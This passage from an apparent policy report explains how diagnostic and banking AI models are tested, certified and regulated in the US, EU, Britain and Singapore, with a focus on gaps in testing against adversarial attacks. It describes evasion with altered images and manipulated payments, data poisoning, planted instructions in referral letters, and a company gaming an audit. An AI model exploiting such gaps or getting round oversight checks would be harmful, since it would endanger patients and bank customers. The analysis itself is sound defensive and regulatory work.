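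The method suits tables and text less well. Random noise would turn a loan application into an impossible record, as an attack designed for images would. The distance would also depend on how the lender weighed a €100 change in income against an extra month on the term. In text, deleting "no" from "no allergy to penicillin" is a tiny edit that reverses the meaning. Researchers have developed certificates that cover a set number of edits, but one covering three changed words wouldn't cover a planted paragraph.

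### Why a certificate isn't yet security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure, mainly because a certificate doesn't show that the model's answer is right. It guarantees only that the answer will stay the same if the input changes by less than a given amount, called the certified radius. A model that called every mole benign would therefore get a certificate for every photograph. Suppose someone alters a photograph of a melanoma by more than the certified radius and the model calls it benign. The software can then issue a certificate for the altered photograph, guaranteeing that further small changes won't affect the wrong answer.

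The choice of distance is also a problem, because rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes so many pixels that it falls far outside the radius, even though the picture looks the same to a person. Rotation is also one of the manipulations that Finlayson thought doctors would be most willing to try. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, so institutions should keep them private. They worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections, and call the result "security theater".

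Cullen and colleagues accept that some protection is better than none, but think the false confidence is likely to outweigh the benefit. That is a prediction about how people will behave, and they offer no measurements of it. Their technical argument is strongest against using a certificate to decide whether to trust an individual scan, because nobody in the clinic knows the right answer yet. On a test set with known answers, certificates can prove a minimum accuracy under attack. If the model classifies 49% of the images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, no attack within that distance can push its accuracy on the test set below 49%.

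### When a certified model fails in use

Cryptography can certify a test result without revealing the model's parameters. A company publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one model. It then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show an auditor that this model reached a certain accuracy on the auditor's data. Customers can later check that the company is still using the same model. By contrast, the certificates that cloud providers offer mostly cover a company's procedures.

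*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that the result can be misleading even when the proof is valid. In its example, an insurer saves money by denying claims. If the insurer sees the auditor's test cases before it commits to a model, it can prepare one that handles those cases correctly but wrongly denies many others. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new data of the same kind. Standard statistical checks on the training data often failed to reveal the manipulation.

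The insurer is hypothetical, and the main experiments used simple decision trees and public datasets. But the weakness doesn't depend on the type of model, and six of the nine published certification schemes the researchers examined were at least partly vulnerable. Several allowed audits on public datasets, which any company could study in advance.

The remedy is to make the company commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test cases at random. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%, tests 10,000 new cases and passes any model that gets at most 7% of them wrong. A model with a true error rate above 9% would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of passing. The auditor can't safely reuse the cases, because the company has seen them. A hospital can apply the same rule without cryptography by withholding its test scans until the vendor has delivered the final model.

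Even a properly run audit of this kind covers only ordinary cases. The 9% limit holds for claims drawn at random from the same population as the test claims, not for claims that a fraudster has altered to fool the model.

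## How is medical AI tested and authorised?

A company that wants to sell a diagnostic model in the United States or the European Union usually has to show an outside reviewer that the model is accurate on ordinary patients. The company has to provide far less evidence about deliberate attacks. US law requires a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, but not a measurement of how often attacks on the model succeed. From August 2, 2028, EU law will come closer to requiring that measurement.

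### When software is a medical device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software, including when it runs in the cloud. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from this definition, such as administrative tools, products that only encourage a healthy lifestyle, and some tools that advise clinicians. An advisory tool is excluded only if the clinician can independently review the reasons for its recommendations and it doesn't analyse medical images. A program that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lung is therefore a device, but one that finds guidelines relevant to a patient's record may not be.

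Many health chatbots fall outside medical device law because whether a product counts as a device depends on its maker's intent, which is judged largely by the maker's claims. A general-purpose chatbot is usually not a device if its developer doesn't market it for diagnosis or treatment, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Features of medical products can also fall outside review. According to MedTech Dive, the diabetes company Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to give wellness recommendations, and said this didn't require an FDA submission.

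The flagship models that recommended thalidomide in the tests by Lee and colleagues were general-purpose. A company that sold the same model to patients as a tool for treating nausea in pregnancy would need FDA authorisation, although the danger to a patient who followed the advice would be the same. The exclusion for advisory tools wouldn't apply, because it covers only tools for health professionals.

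### Routes to the US market

To sell a cloud-hosted model that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lung, a company would probably use the FDA's 510(k) route, which most AI devices have taken. It must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. If no suitable predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can make a De Novo request. The FDA then creates a new category of device and can set conditions that later products in that category must also meet. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the company must prove safety and effectiveness without relying on a comparison to another device.

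The 510(k) route is a limited check on robustness because the new product has no earlier result to match if nobody attacked the predicate with altered images.

### What the law requires, and what the FDA only recommends

Since 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set security requirements for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly, including connections to a cloud provider and even USB ports that the maker never intended for internet use.

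The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a guidance document issued on February 3, explains what companies should submit. The FDA says that "should" in the guidance means recommended, not required. The table separates the main recommendations from the requirements of section 524B.

| Item | What the FDA recommends | Does section 524B name it? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Identify how an attacker could reach the device and everything connected to it, including through suppliers and updates | No |
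| Risk assessment | Judge how easily someone could exploit each weakness, before and after any fix | No |
| Software inventory | List the software components, including those from other companies, in a machine-readable format | Yes |
| Security testing | Report the methods, duration and findings, and how independent the testers were | No |
| Update plan | Explain who looks for new weaknesses and how quickly fixes will reach customers | Yes |

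A company can't ignore the items that section 524B doesn't name. The law also requires processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, so a company without a threat model would have to satisfy the FDA in some other way. Separate, binding quality rules require manufacturers to manage risks and test whether a design meets its requirements. Revised quality rules took effect on February 2, 2026, and the FDA updated its guidance a day later to match them. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), the FDA updated the guidance through a procedure meant for minor changes, so the revision didn't introduce a new policy on attacks.

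Several of the recommendations apply well to attacks on AI. The FDA advises manufacturers to assume that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter the data passing through it. A company that assumes this would have to consider what happens if someone changes an X-ray between the archive and the model. The FDA also wants an analysis of how one attack could harm many patients at once, which is the main danger when hospitals share a hosted model. And it advises companies to judge a weakness by how easily someone could exploit it, because past incidents are a poor guide to the probability of an attack.

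The recommended tests are less suitable for detecting adversarial attacks. Fuzz testing feeds software malformed or unexpected inputs to see whether it fails, and penetration testers try to find and exploit security weaknesses. An adversarial X-ray is a valid file that a genuine user can submit, so the classifiers that Finlayson and colleagues reduced to 0% accuracy could have passed both a fuzz test and a conventional penetration test.

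An FDA reviewer can still ask about such attacks. The guidance recommends evidence that the company's protections work against each threat in its threat model. A company that lists altered images as a threat should therefore be able to show how well its defence performed against them. It avoids the question if it leaves altered images out of the threat model and no reviewer notices.

Fixing a weakness is also harder in a model than in ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a flaw in a login page without affecting anything else, but making a classifier resistant to altered images usually means retraining it, which can change its answers for every patient. Section 524B requires companies to release updates for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular schedule, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks.

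### Guidance written for AI

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) deals directly with attacks on models, but it is only a draft, published in January 2025 and marked "Not for implementation". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

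The draft lists seven risks that an attacker could create or exploit:

- data poisoning;
- model evasion;
- model inversion or stealing;
- leakage of private data;
- overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely and copes badly with new patients;
- bias;
- performance drift, in which accuracy declines as the data change.

Overfitting, bias and drift usually arise without an attacker. Including them makes sense because an attacker could cause them deliberately, for example by gradually shifting the data a model receives. But a company could then write a long section on AI security that is mostly about ordinary quality problems.

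Under the draft, a company should explain why its security tests are appropriate for the risks to its model, and should carry out at least fuzz and penetration testing. The FDA suggests that companies "consider" countering evasion with adversarial training and strict checks that inputs follow expected patterns. It also wants them to explain how they handle any loss of accuracy from such training. The draft's cybersecurity section doesn't call for an attack success rate or accuracy under attack. The input checks would stop a corrupted file, but probably not an X-ray with faint noise.

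The draft is much more precise about ordinary accuracy. It advises companies to keep test data away from the people developing the model and generally to use data from different hospitals from those that supplied the training images. Test data from three or more US sites in different regions may be appropriate. The draft also advises companies to set the criteria for success in advance and report results by sex, age, race and make of equipment. This advice could help a company design a convincing test of whether its X-ray reader works for older women, but the draft offers no comparable help in testing whether the reader withstands a 1% change in brightness.

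AAMI, a US association that writes standards for medical technology, filled part of the gap in 2025 with CR515, a report on security threats specific to machine learning. It chose a short consensus report because a full standard would have taken longer. In March 2026, AAMI (2026) announced that the FDA had added CR515 to its database of recognised standards. Companies can cite a recognised standard in their submissions but don't have to follow it.

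CR515 describes 15 types of threat, including evasion, poisoning, tampering with a model's output and compromised software libraries, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. It helps companies decide which attacks to consider, so they are less likely to overlook altered images when writing a threat model. Identifying a possible attack does not establish how often it works.

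Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises device makers, also reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about AI security since the draft and CR515 appeared. Some of the questions surprised companies whose products have only a USB port. The firm gives no figures, but its account suggests that reviewers are raising these subjects before the draft is final.

### Updates under a pre-authorised plan

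A significant change to an authorised device normally needs a new submission, which is awkward for models that developers retrain often. A predetermined change control plan describes which changes the company intends to make, how it will test them, what results they must achieve and what harm they could do. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes later without a new submission. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI on December 4, 2024, according to Enzai's *FDA Issues Draft Lifecycle Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

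Suppose the plan for the X-ray reader allows retraining on images from new scanners, as long as sensitivity stays at or above 90% and specificity at or above 95%. Retraining raises sensitivity from 91% to 93% and leaves specificity at 96%, so the company releases the new version. If retraining has also raised the share of altered images that fool the model from 40% to 80%, the tests in the plan won't detect it. The company would need another criterion, such as a maximum success rate for a specified attack with a set limit on changes to the image.

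The plan could also delay a security fix. If adversarial training cut the X-ray reader's sensitivity from 91% to 89%, the hardened version would fail the plan's test, and the company might need a new submission to release it. Companies that expect to harden their models could agree in advance how much accuracy a model may lose.

### Generative AI

A chatbot is harder to test than a classifier for collapsed lung, which gives one of two answers. It can receive almost any question and word its reply in countless ways, so a company can test only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to the FDA's web page, the paper is not even draft guidance and doesn't propose any change of policy.

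The paper outlines a way of rating risk on two axes. The law firm Knobbe Martens describes them as what the AI does and what happens if someone relies on an error. National Law Review (2026) instead names the clinical significance of the output and how independently the system acts, but notes that the paper doesn't fix the exact axes. By either account, a chatbot that drafts appointment letters would get less scrutiny than one that adjusts insulin doses. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that tools for patients may need stronger controls than tools for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake.

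The FDA is considering a pre-sale "competency" assessment loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. According to the National Law Review, the developer would first test the AI on standard benchmarks, then confirm its performance in real or simulated clinical use. Neither step includes attempts to mislead the AI.

That would be a serious omission because exams are poor at detecting manipulation, as Yang and colleagues found with their poisoned versions of GPT-4o. A language model that passes an exam may still drop a diagnosis because of a sentence hidden in a referral letter, which a doctor who passed the same exam is unlikely to do. Comparing models with doctors would be safer if the assessment included planted instructions and forged guidelines.

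The paper also discusses the foundation models that many medical products run on. A device maker that rents one from a cloud provider doesn't control its training or updates, so the FDA raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying model as well as the finished product. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions for the public, some of them about master files for foundation models and about AI agents. A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information that device makers can refer to without seeing. This could help a small company whose supplier won't reveal how it trained a model, but the file would be of little help after the supplier replaces the model it describes.

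Patients, health care providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments on the paper before the comment period closed on October 19, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Lawyers told MedTech Dive that generative AI doesn't fit neatly into the current rules for devices, and one of them, Kayla Cristales, called the paper a step in the right direction. The FDA plans to write draft guidance on generative AI in the current fiscal year, so final recommendations, let alone binding ones, are probably some way off.

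### The EU's AI Act

In the EU, diagnostic software must comply with the Medical Device Regulation. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to check products. These rules require software makers to manage security risks, but they don't mention adversarial examples.

The EU AI Act contains the most explicit legal duty concerning adversarial attacks of any regime discussed here. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as "high-risk" if the device needs a check by a notified body. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs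 designed to make the model err.

The Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than security researchers do. In Article 15 it mainly means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, while deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. A company could therefore report excellent robustness to blurred scans without having tested adversarial ones, but it would still have to address attacks separately.

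Other parts of the Act come close to requiring a measured result. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "against which the high-risk AI system has been tested and validated". The technical file must describe the metrics and include the test reports, so a hospital should be able to read what the company tested. But the Act sets no minimum score and doesn't specify which attacks to try, so one company might report a strong white-box test while another reports a few random disturbances.

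These duties were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on July 24, moved the date to August 2, 2028. For credit scoring and other uses that the Act lists separately, the duties apply from December 2, 2027.

Under the amendment, the usual approval procedure for a medical device also covers the AI Act's requirements, so companies do not have to go through two separate approvals. Notified bodies for medical devices can check both sets of requirements at first if they have already shown certain competences, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. Organisations used to checking clinical evidence will therefore have to judge whether defences against adversarial images are adequate.

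The European Commission may narrow Article 15 before it applies to medical devices. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's duties because product law already gives equal or better protection. That deadline is from the Official Journal, though Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives August 2028. The Commission can't lower the overall level of protection, and it would be hard to argue that the device rules already protect equally well against evasion and poisoning, since they don't mention either.

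Another new provision treats products that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. It should make little difference to diagnostic software, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

A model on sale before August 2, 2028 has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers every unit of the same design, so a company that starts selling an X-ray reader in July 2028 can keep selling it to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some used in public hospitals, must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption gives companies a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even if a redesign would make it more secure.

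The lack of technical standards was one of the main reasons for the delay. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, but work on these standards is late, according to the amending regulation. The regulation requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and product law together, and to publish guidelines on combining the two by August 1, 2027. Until a standard for testing robustness exists, companies and notified bodies will have to agree case by case on what is "appropriate".

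### British practice

Great Britain has its own device rules, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces, but it also accepts many devices approved under EU rules. The MHRA has run a programme called AI Airlock, in which companies and regulators work through problems with real products before the regulators decide how to regulate them.

The National Health Service (NHS) in England adds its own checks. Under its clinical safety standards, the manufacturer must assess how a digital product could harm patients, and the NHS organisation that installs it must do the same for its own setting. Buyers also use a questionnaire, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, that covers clinical safety, data protection and technical security. None of these sets a minimum score for accuracy under attack, but a hospital could use its own safety assessment to ask who could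 alter a scan in its archive and whether anyone would notice.

### What a hospital can check for itself

Hospitals can learn little about a model's robustness from public documents. The FDA publishes a summary for most authorised devices, which typically describes the intended use, the predicate device and the results of accuracy tests. No rule requires the summary to include the model's performance under attack, and such figures are hard to find. The threat model and the penetration test report stay in the company's confidential submission, so hospitals have to ask the vendor for them.

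The FDA encourages companies to give customers security information with the device, such as the software inventory, an explanation of what the logs record and the date when security updates will stop. A hospital can use the inventory to find out quickly whether a newly reported flaw in a software library affects its X-ray reader. But a model's name and version in the inventory wouldn't show how easily the model is fooled by altered images.

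Before relying on the X-ray reader, a hospital can run it on past scans with known diagnoses, then on current scans without showing the results to doctors. This may reveal a threshold that doesn't suit local patients or a scanner whose images the model reads badly. The results will be rough. If the model finds 45 of 50 collapsed lungs, its sensitivity on such cases could be from about 78% to 97%.

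A vendor's contract may forbid customers from attacking its service, but with the vendor's agreement a hospital can test its own part of the path scans take to the model. Staff could replace a scan in an invented patient's record with a visibly different one and see whether any checksum, log or person detects the swap. The test requires no knowledge of the model, and it covers the connection between the hospital's archive and the vendor's software, which neither the FDA nor a notified body can inspect at each hospital.

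The hospital depends on the vendor's test reports to assess the model itself. It can also ask whether the vendor has a pre-authorised change plan, and repeat its own accuracy check after each update. The FDA doesn't generally require a performance monitoring plan for devices that take the 510(k) route, so the vendor may not notice if the model starts to fail on the hospital's patients.

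## How are financial models validated and supervised?

A US bank can generally start using a fraud detector or a credit model without a government agency's approval, whereas most diagnostic models need FDA authorisation. The bank validates the model itself or hires someone to do so, and government examiners check how well the bank manages its models. Banks call this work model risk management, and it includes keeping an inventory of models, validating and monitoring them, and deciding who is responsible for each. The main exception is that, in many countries, a bank needs its supervisor's approval to use a model to calculate how much capital it must hold.

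Examiners can ask about a model years after the bank started using it. But a large bank may have hundreds of models, so examiners look closely at only some of them. Passing an examination doesn't show that any particular model would withstand an attack.

### The US guidance on conventional models

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the model risk guidance that US banks had followed since 2011. Bankers know the old guidance as SR 11-7 and the new one as SR 26-2 or OCC Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering.

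The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A machine-learning fraud detector fits this definition, but a fixed rule that blocks any transfer above a certain amount does not. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and examiners won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

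The new guidance doesn't mention deliberate manipulation, and the words "attack", "manipulation", "fraud" and "security" don't appear in it. It also no longer advises banks, as the 2011 version did, to check whether small changes in a model's inputs cause unexpectedly large changes in its output, which is the weakness that evasion attacks exploit.

A bank could treat attacks as a model risk under the guidance, which defines model risk as the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output, whatever the cause, and lists input quality among the factors that affect it. But the guidance doesn't require banks to consider attacks or test for them.

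### One rented fraud detector under the guidance

Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets rents a cloud-hosted detector that scores every card payment. The bank first judges the detector's materiality, which depends on how much of the bank's business relies on the output and what the output is used for. It rates the detector as highly material, so the guidance calls for rigorous oversight. But materiality doesn't depend on whether anyone has a motive to cause errors. A model that forecasts how much cash each branch needs could get the same rating, even though few people would gain from fooling it.

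The bank then reviews the detector's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data make sense for the job. The guidance acknowledges that the vendor may refuse to share its code or training data, but still advises the bank to learn about the design, the development data and the model's performance. A reviewer who had read *FraudBench* would ask which of the detector's inputs a fraudster can control. The guidance doesn't suggest this question, and the vendor may treat the list of inputs as a trade secret.

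Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a bank accepts any fraud detector that catches at least 75% of frauds, and it tests one that catches 80% of ordinary frauds but only 10% of those that fraudsters have manipulated to evade it. If manipulated frauds make up 1% of the frauds in the test data, the detector catches 79.3% overall and passes, as it would even if it caught none of the manipulated ones.

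Once the detector is in use, the bank monitors its sensitivity and reviews the detector if sensitivity falls below 75%. This happens only when more than about 7% of frauds are manipulated. If the bank faces 1,000 frauds a month, fraudsters could manipulate 70 of them without triggering a review, and 63 of the 70 would succeed. At $1,000 each, the bank would lose $63,000 a month on the manipulated frauds, compared with $14,000 if the detector worked normally on them. Even this calculation assumes that customers report every fraud. An attack test before launch could have revealed that the detector catches only 10% of manipulated frauds.

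The guidance's best safeguard here is "effective challenge", a critical review by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get changes made. A good challenger could insist on an attack test. But model reviewers are often statisticians, and they and the security team may each regard testing the detector against attacks as the other's job. Both teams can easily overlook a manipulated payment, because the fraudster doesn't need to break into anything. The OCC covers security rules separately, in publications such as its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026).

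The guidance also advises banks to consider risks that several of their models share, such as reliance on the same data. This advice covers models within one bank, not one model that many banks rent. If 100 banks, each with $2 billion in assets, rent the same detector, their combined assets are $200 billion, but each bank is well below the size for which the agencies mainly wrote the guidance.

### The examiners' framework for generative AI and agents

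On November 4, 2026, the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess the types of AI that the April guidance excludes. A notice, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), announced it as Bulletin 2026-54. In the framework, the OCC (2026) follows a recent executive order in using "super intelligence" as a new name for AI, so the term doesn't mean that a system is smarter than people. The OCC says that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed and approved it.

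The framework has 16 components, grouped into six "pillars". The right-hand column of this table applies them to an invented agent that pays a company's bills.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | Pay invoices from approved suppliers, up to $10,000 each |
| Risk | What happens if it goes wrong | The bank may not be able to recover an instant payment |
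| Control | What prevents an unsafe action | A fixed program checks each recipient against a list |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | Staff watch the payments, and a named executive is responsible |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and recovers | Staff suspend the agent and pay urgent bills themselves |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls work | Attack tests, audits and records from the vendor |

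Controls can become stricter as the possible consequences grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. Whether the bank can reverse an action also matters. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces four illustrative risk tiers. The highest tier includes autonomous payment agents, real-time credit decisions and the release of payments held for suspected fraud, while the lowest includes internal productivity tools.

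Unlike the April guidance, the framework deals directly with attacks. It identifies prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and model extraction as threats, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that evidence that controls work can include adversarial and red-team testing. Monitoring may also cover rare events that could cause serious harm, not only average performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). That would help in cases like the fraud detector example, where a good average hid the manipulated cases.

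The framework also covers ways to stop an agent, including kill switches, which shut it down, and circuit breakers, which suspend it automatically when something looks wrong. Someone has to notice a problem before using a kill switch. If that takes ten minutes, an agent that makes 20 payments a minute of $500 each could send $100,000 to a criminal. A rate limit of $5,000 an hour would cap that loss at $5,000, but it would also delay legitimate payments on a busy day.

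The April guidance and the November framework cover different types of AI, so a fraud control that combines those types can come under both. For example, a conventional model might put suspicious payments on hold and an AI agent might decide which ones to release. The framework encourages close attention to the agent, including tests with hostile inputs. But a fraudster who fools the conventional model avoids the hold, so the payment never reaches the agent.

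### Vendors behind vendors

A bank may buy customer service software from one company without realising that it runs on another company's language model. Greenberg Traurig calls this a "nested" or fourth-party arrangement. The bank has no contract with the model's developer and may not hear about an update that makes the model easier to attack, but it remains accountable if the software harms customers. The framework suggests that banks consider how vendors will notify them of changes and incidents, and who will pay for errors.

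US agencies have also proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on suppliers. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, the agencies say banks often applied it too broadly and gave every supplier the same heavy oversight. Under the proposal, banks would match their checks to each supplier's risk and could accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical. Like the model guidance, the proposal would set no enforceable standards. Comments were due by November 16, but the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced an extension.

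A bank that matches its checks to risk should apply more scrutiny to a fraud detector it rents from a vendor. But it can judge the risk correctly only if it knows how easily the model can be fooled, and the vendor may be the only one able to find that out.

### What examiners can ask, and what they can demand

Examiners were asking banks about AI before the November framework. A June 2026 Reuters report carried by CNA described examiners asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. They also asked who has the authority to shut a system down and how the bank would leave a vendor that suffered a security breach. By October, examiners were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed models and how they kept AI agents from exceeding their authority, according to Khaleej Times.

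Examiners have less power to demand changes. The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and the agency doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

The usual formal tool for making a bank fix a weakness is a "matter requiring attention". Since November 2, 2026, OCC and FDIC examiners have been able to issue one only for an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets a test of material financial risk. According to Crowell & Moring, departing from the framework isn't enough, but the risk test can support a demand before any loss occurs. An examiner who learns that a bank has never tested its own payment agent by attacking it can raise the concern, but can't issue a formal demand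 without connecting it to a legal violation or a material financial risk. Without test results, the examiner may find it hard to show how large the risk is.

### The EU: credit scoring is high-risk, fraud detection isn't

From December 2, 2027, the EU's AI Act will treat models that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The duties in Article 15, including measures against poisoned data and manipulated inputs, will then apply to them. Models that score companies aren't on the high-risk list. It is unclear how many traditional scorecards count as AI, because European Commission guidelines from February 2025 exclude some uses of logistic regression from the Act's definition.

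A notified body generally has to check a diagnostic model, but the provider of a credit scoring model assesses its own compliance. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is the provider, so it writes the technical file, decides which attacks to test and declares that the model complies. National financial supervisors will normally enforce the rules for banks. They can examine the file, but no outside body has to approve the model before the bank uses it.

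The Act expressly excludes AI that detects financial fraud from its high-risk list. It also excludes customer identity checks from the high-risk category for biometrics, and it has no separate entry for payment agents or trading models. Banks therefore won't have to meet Article 15 for identity checks, although the clearest real attacks on financial AI target them. This is because the list mainly concerns harm to people's rights. A wrongly refused loan can keep someone from buying a home, whereas lawmakers saw fraud detection as a protection for customers and banks.

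That reasoning gives little weight to false positives in fraud detection, which can leave an honest customer without access to their money. The high-risk rules would probably cover the system behind the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, because the Act lists systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits or has to repay them. They impose no duties on a bank for a fraud detection system that wrongly blocks a customer's account.

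Banks can't protect credit models from attack by keeping every detail secret. Under the Act, people who receive a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system can ask for an explanation of the system's role. US lenders must already give rejected applicants the main reasons for a refusal. Applicants can use this information to correct mistakes, but a dishonest applicant can also use it to choose which unverified field to falsify next time.

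### DORA tests the bank's systems

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 17, 2025. It covers all the information technology a firm depends on, including fraud detectors and payment agents. Most firms must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. The law lists suitable methods, including vulnerability scans, source code reviews and penetration tests, but does not mention attacks that use manipulated model inputs.

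Supervisors also select some firms for threat-led penetration testing, which normally takes place at least every three years. Testers study which criminals are likely to target the firm, then imitate them against its live systems. This could test a fraud detector very well if the testers tried to get a fraudulent transfer approved, because they would face the real threshold, the real data and the staff who review alerts. But they may instead spend the whole exercise trying to break into the payment system, and the bank would then learn little about whether a customer could fool the detector with a carefully chosen payment. If the vendor updates the detector every month, the bank will also use about 36 versions between tests held three years apart.

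DORA requires banks' contracts for critical functions to include rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and it requires suppliers to take part in threat-led tests where relevant. This would make it harder for a fraud-detection vendor to prohibit all testing, as some hospital suppliers may do.

The law also created direct oversight of technology companies on which many financial firms depend. The European supervisory authorities published their first list of critical providers in November 2025. The 19 companies on it include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A lead overseer can demand information, inspect the provider and recommend changes. It can fine a provider that refuses to cooperate with its investigations but can't directly force a provider to accept a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks suspend their use of the service.

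This oversight addresses the risk that one provider's failure could affect hundreds of banks at once, a problem no single bank can solve. It mainly covers whether the provider's services are secure and stay available, but a bank's fraud detector can approve manipulated payments even when the cloud service it runs on is working perfectly. US agencies can also legally examine some companies that serve banks, but they publish no equivalent of the EU's list.

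### Britain and Singapore

British and Singaporean supervisors haven't separated generative AI from other models as US agencies have. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its model risk principles, SS1/23, since May 17, 2024. They apply only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, which excludes many small banks. The five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage from models that perform badly. Each bank must also give a senior manager overall responsibility for model risk.

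The principles do not set a minimum level of performance for models under attack. Britain's largest financial firms also undergo CBEST, a programme of simulated attacks on live systems. CBEST is similar to DORA's threat-led tests and has the same limits when used to test models. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, has relied on existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI, and has let firms try out AI systems under its supervision.

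In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British authorities for taking a wait-and-see approach. It recommended stress tests built around AI failures and complained that the government had not yet designated any critical third parties, a status that would bring cloud and AI providers under direct oversight. Since then, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank have pressed banks to improve their plans for recovering from AI-related disruption, according to Khaleej Times. Such plans help after an attack that stops a service, but if a fraud detector approves the wrong payments, the bank can't start recovering until someone notices.

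The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in financial AI in 2018. In 2024 it reviewed how banks manage AI models and warned separately about cyber risks from generative AI, including manipulation of a model's output. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, with a 12-month transition period once they are final. The proposal covers generative AI and agents as well as conventional models. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it.

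A single set of guidelines for all types of AI avoids the split in the US rules between the model that holds a payment and the agent that releases it, but it doesn't guarantee better testing. A Singaporean bank could list its fraud detector in the inventory, rate it as high-risk and still test it only on ordinary payments.

### Flexibility or gaps?

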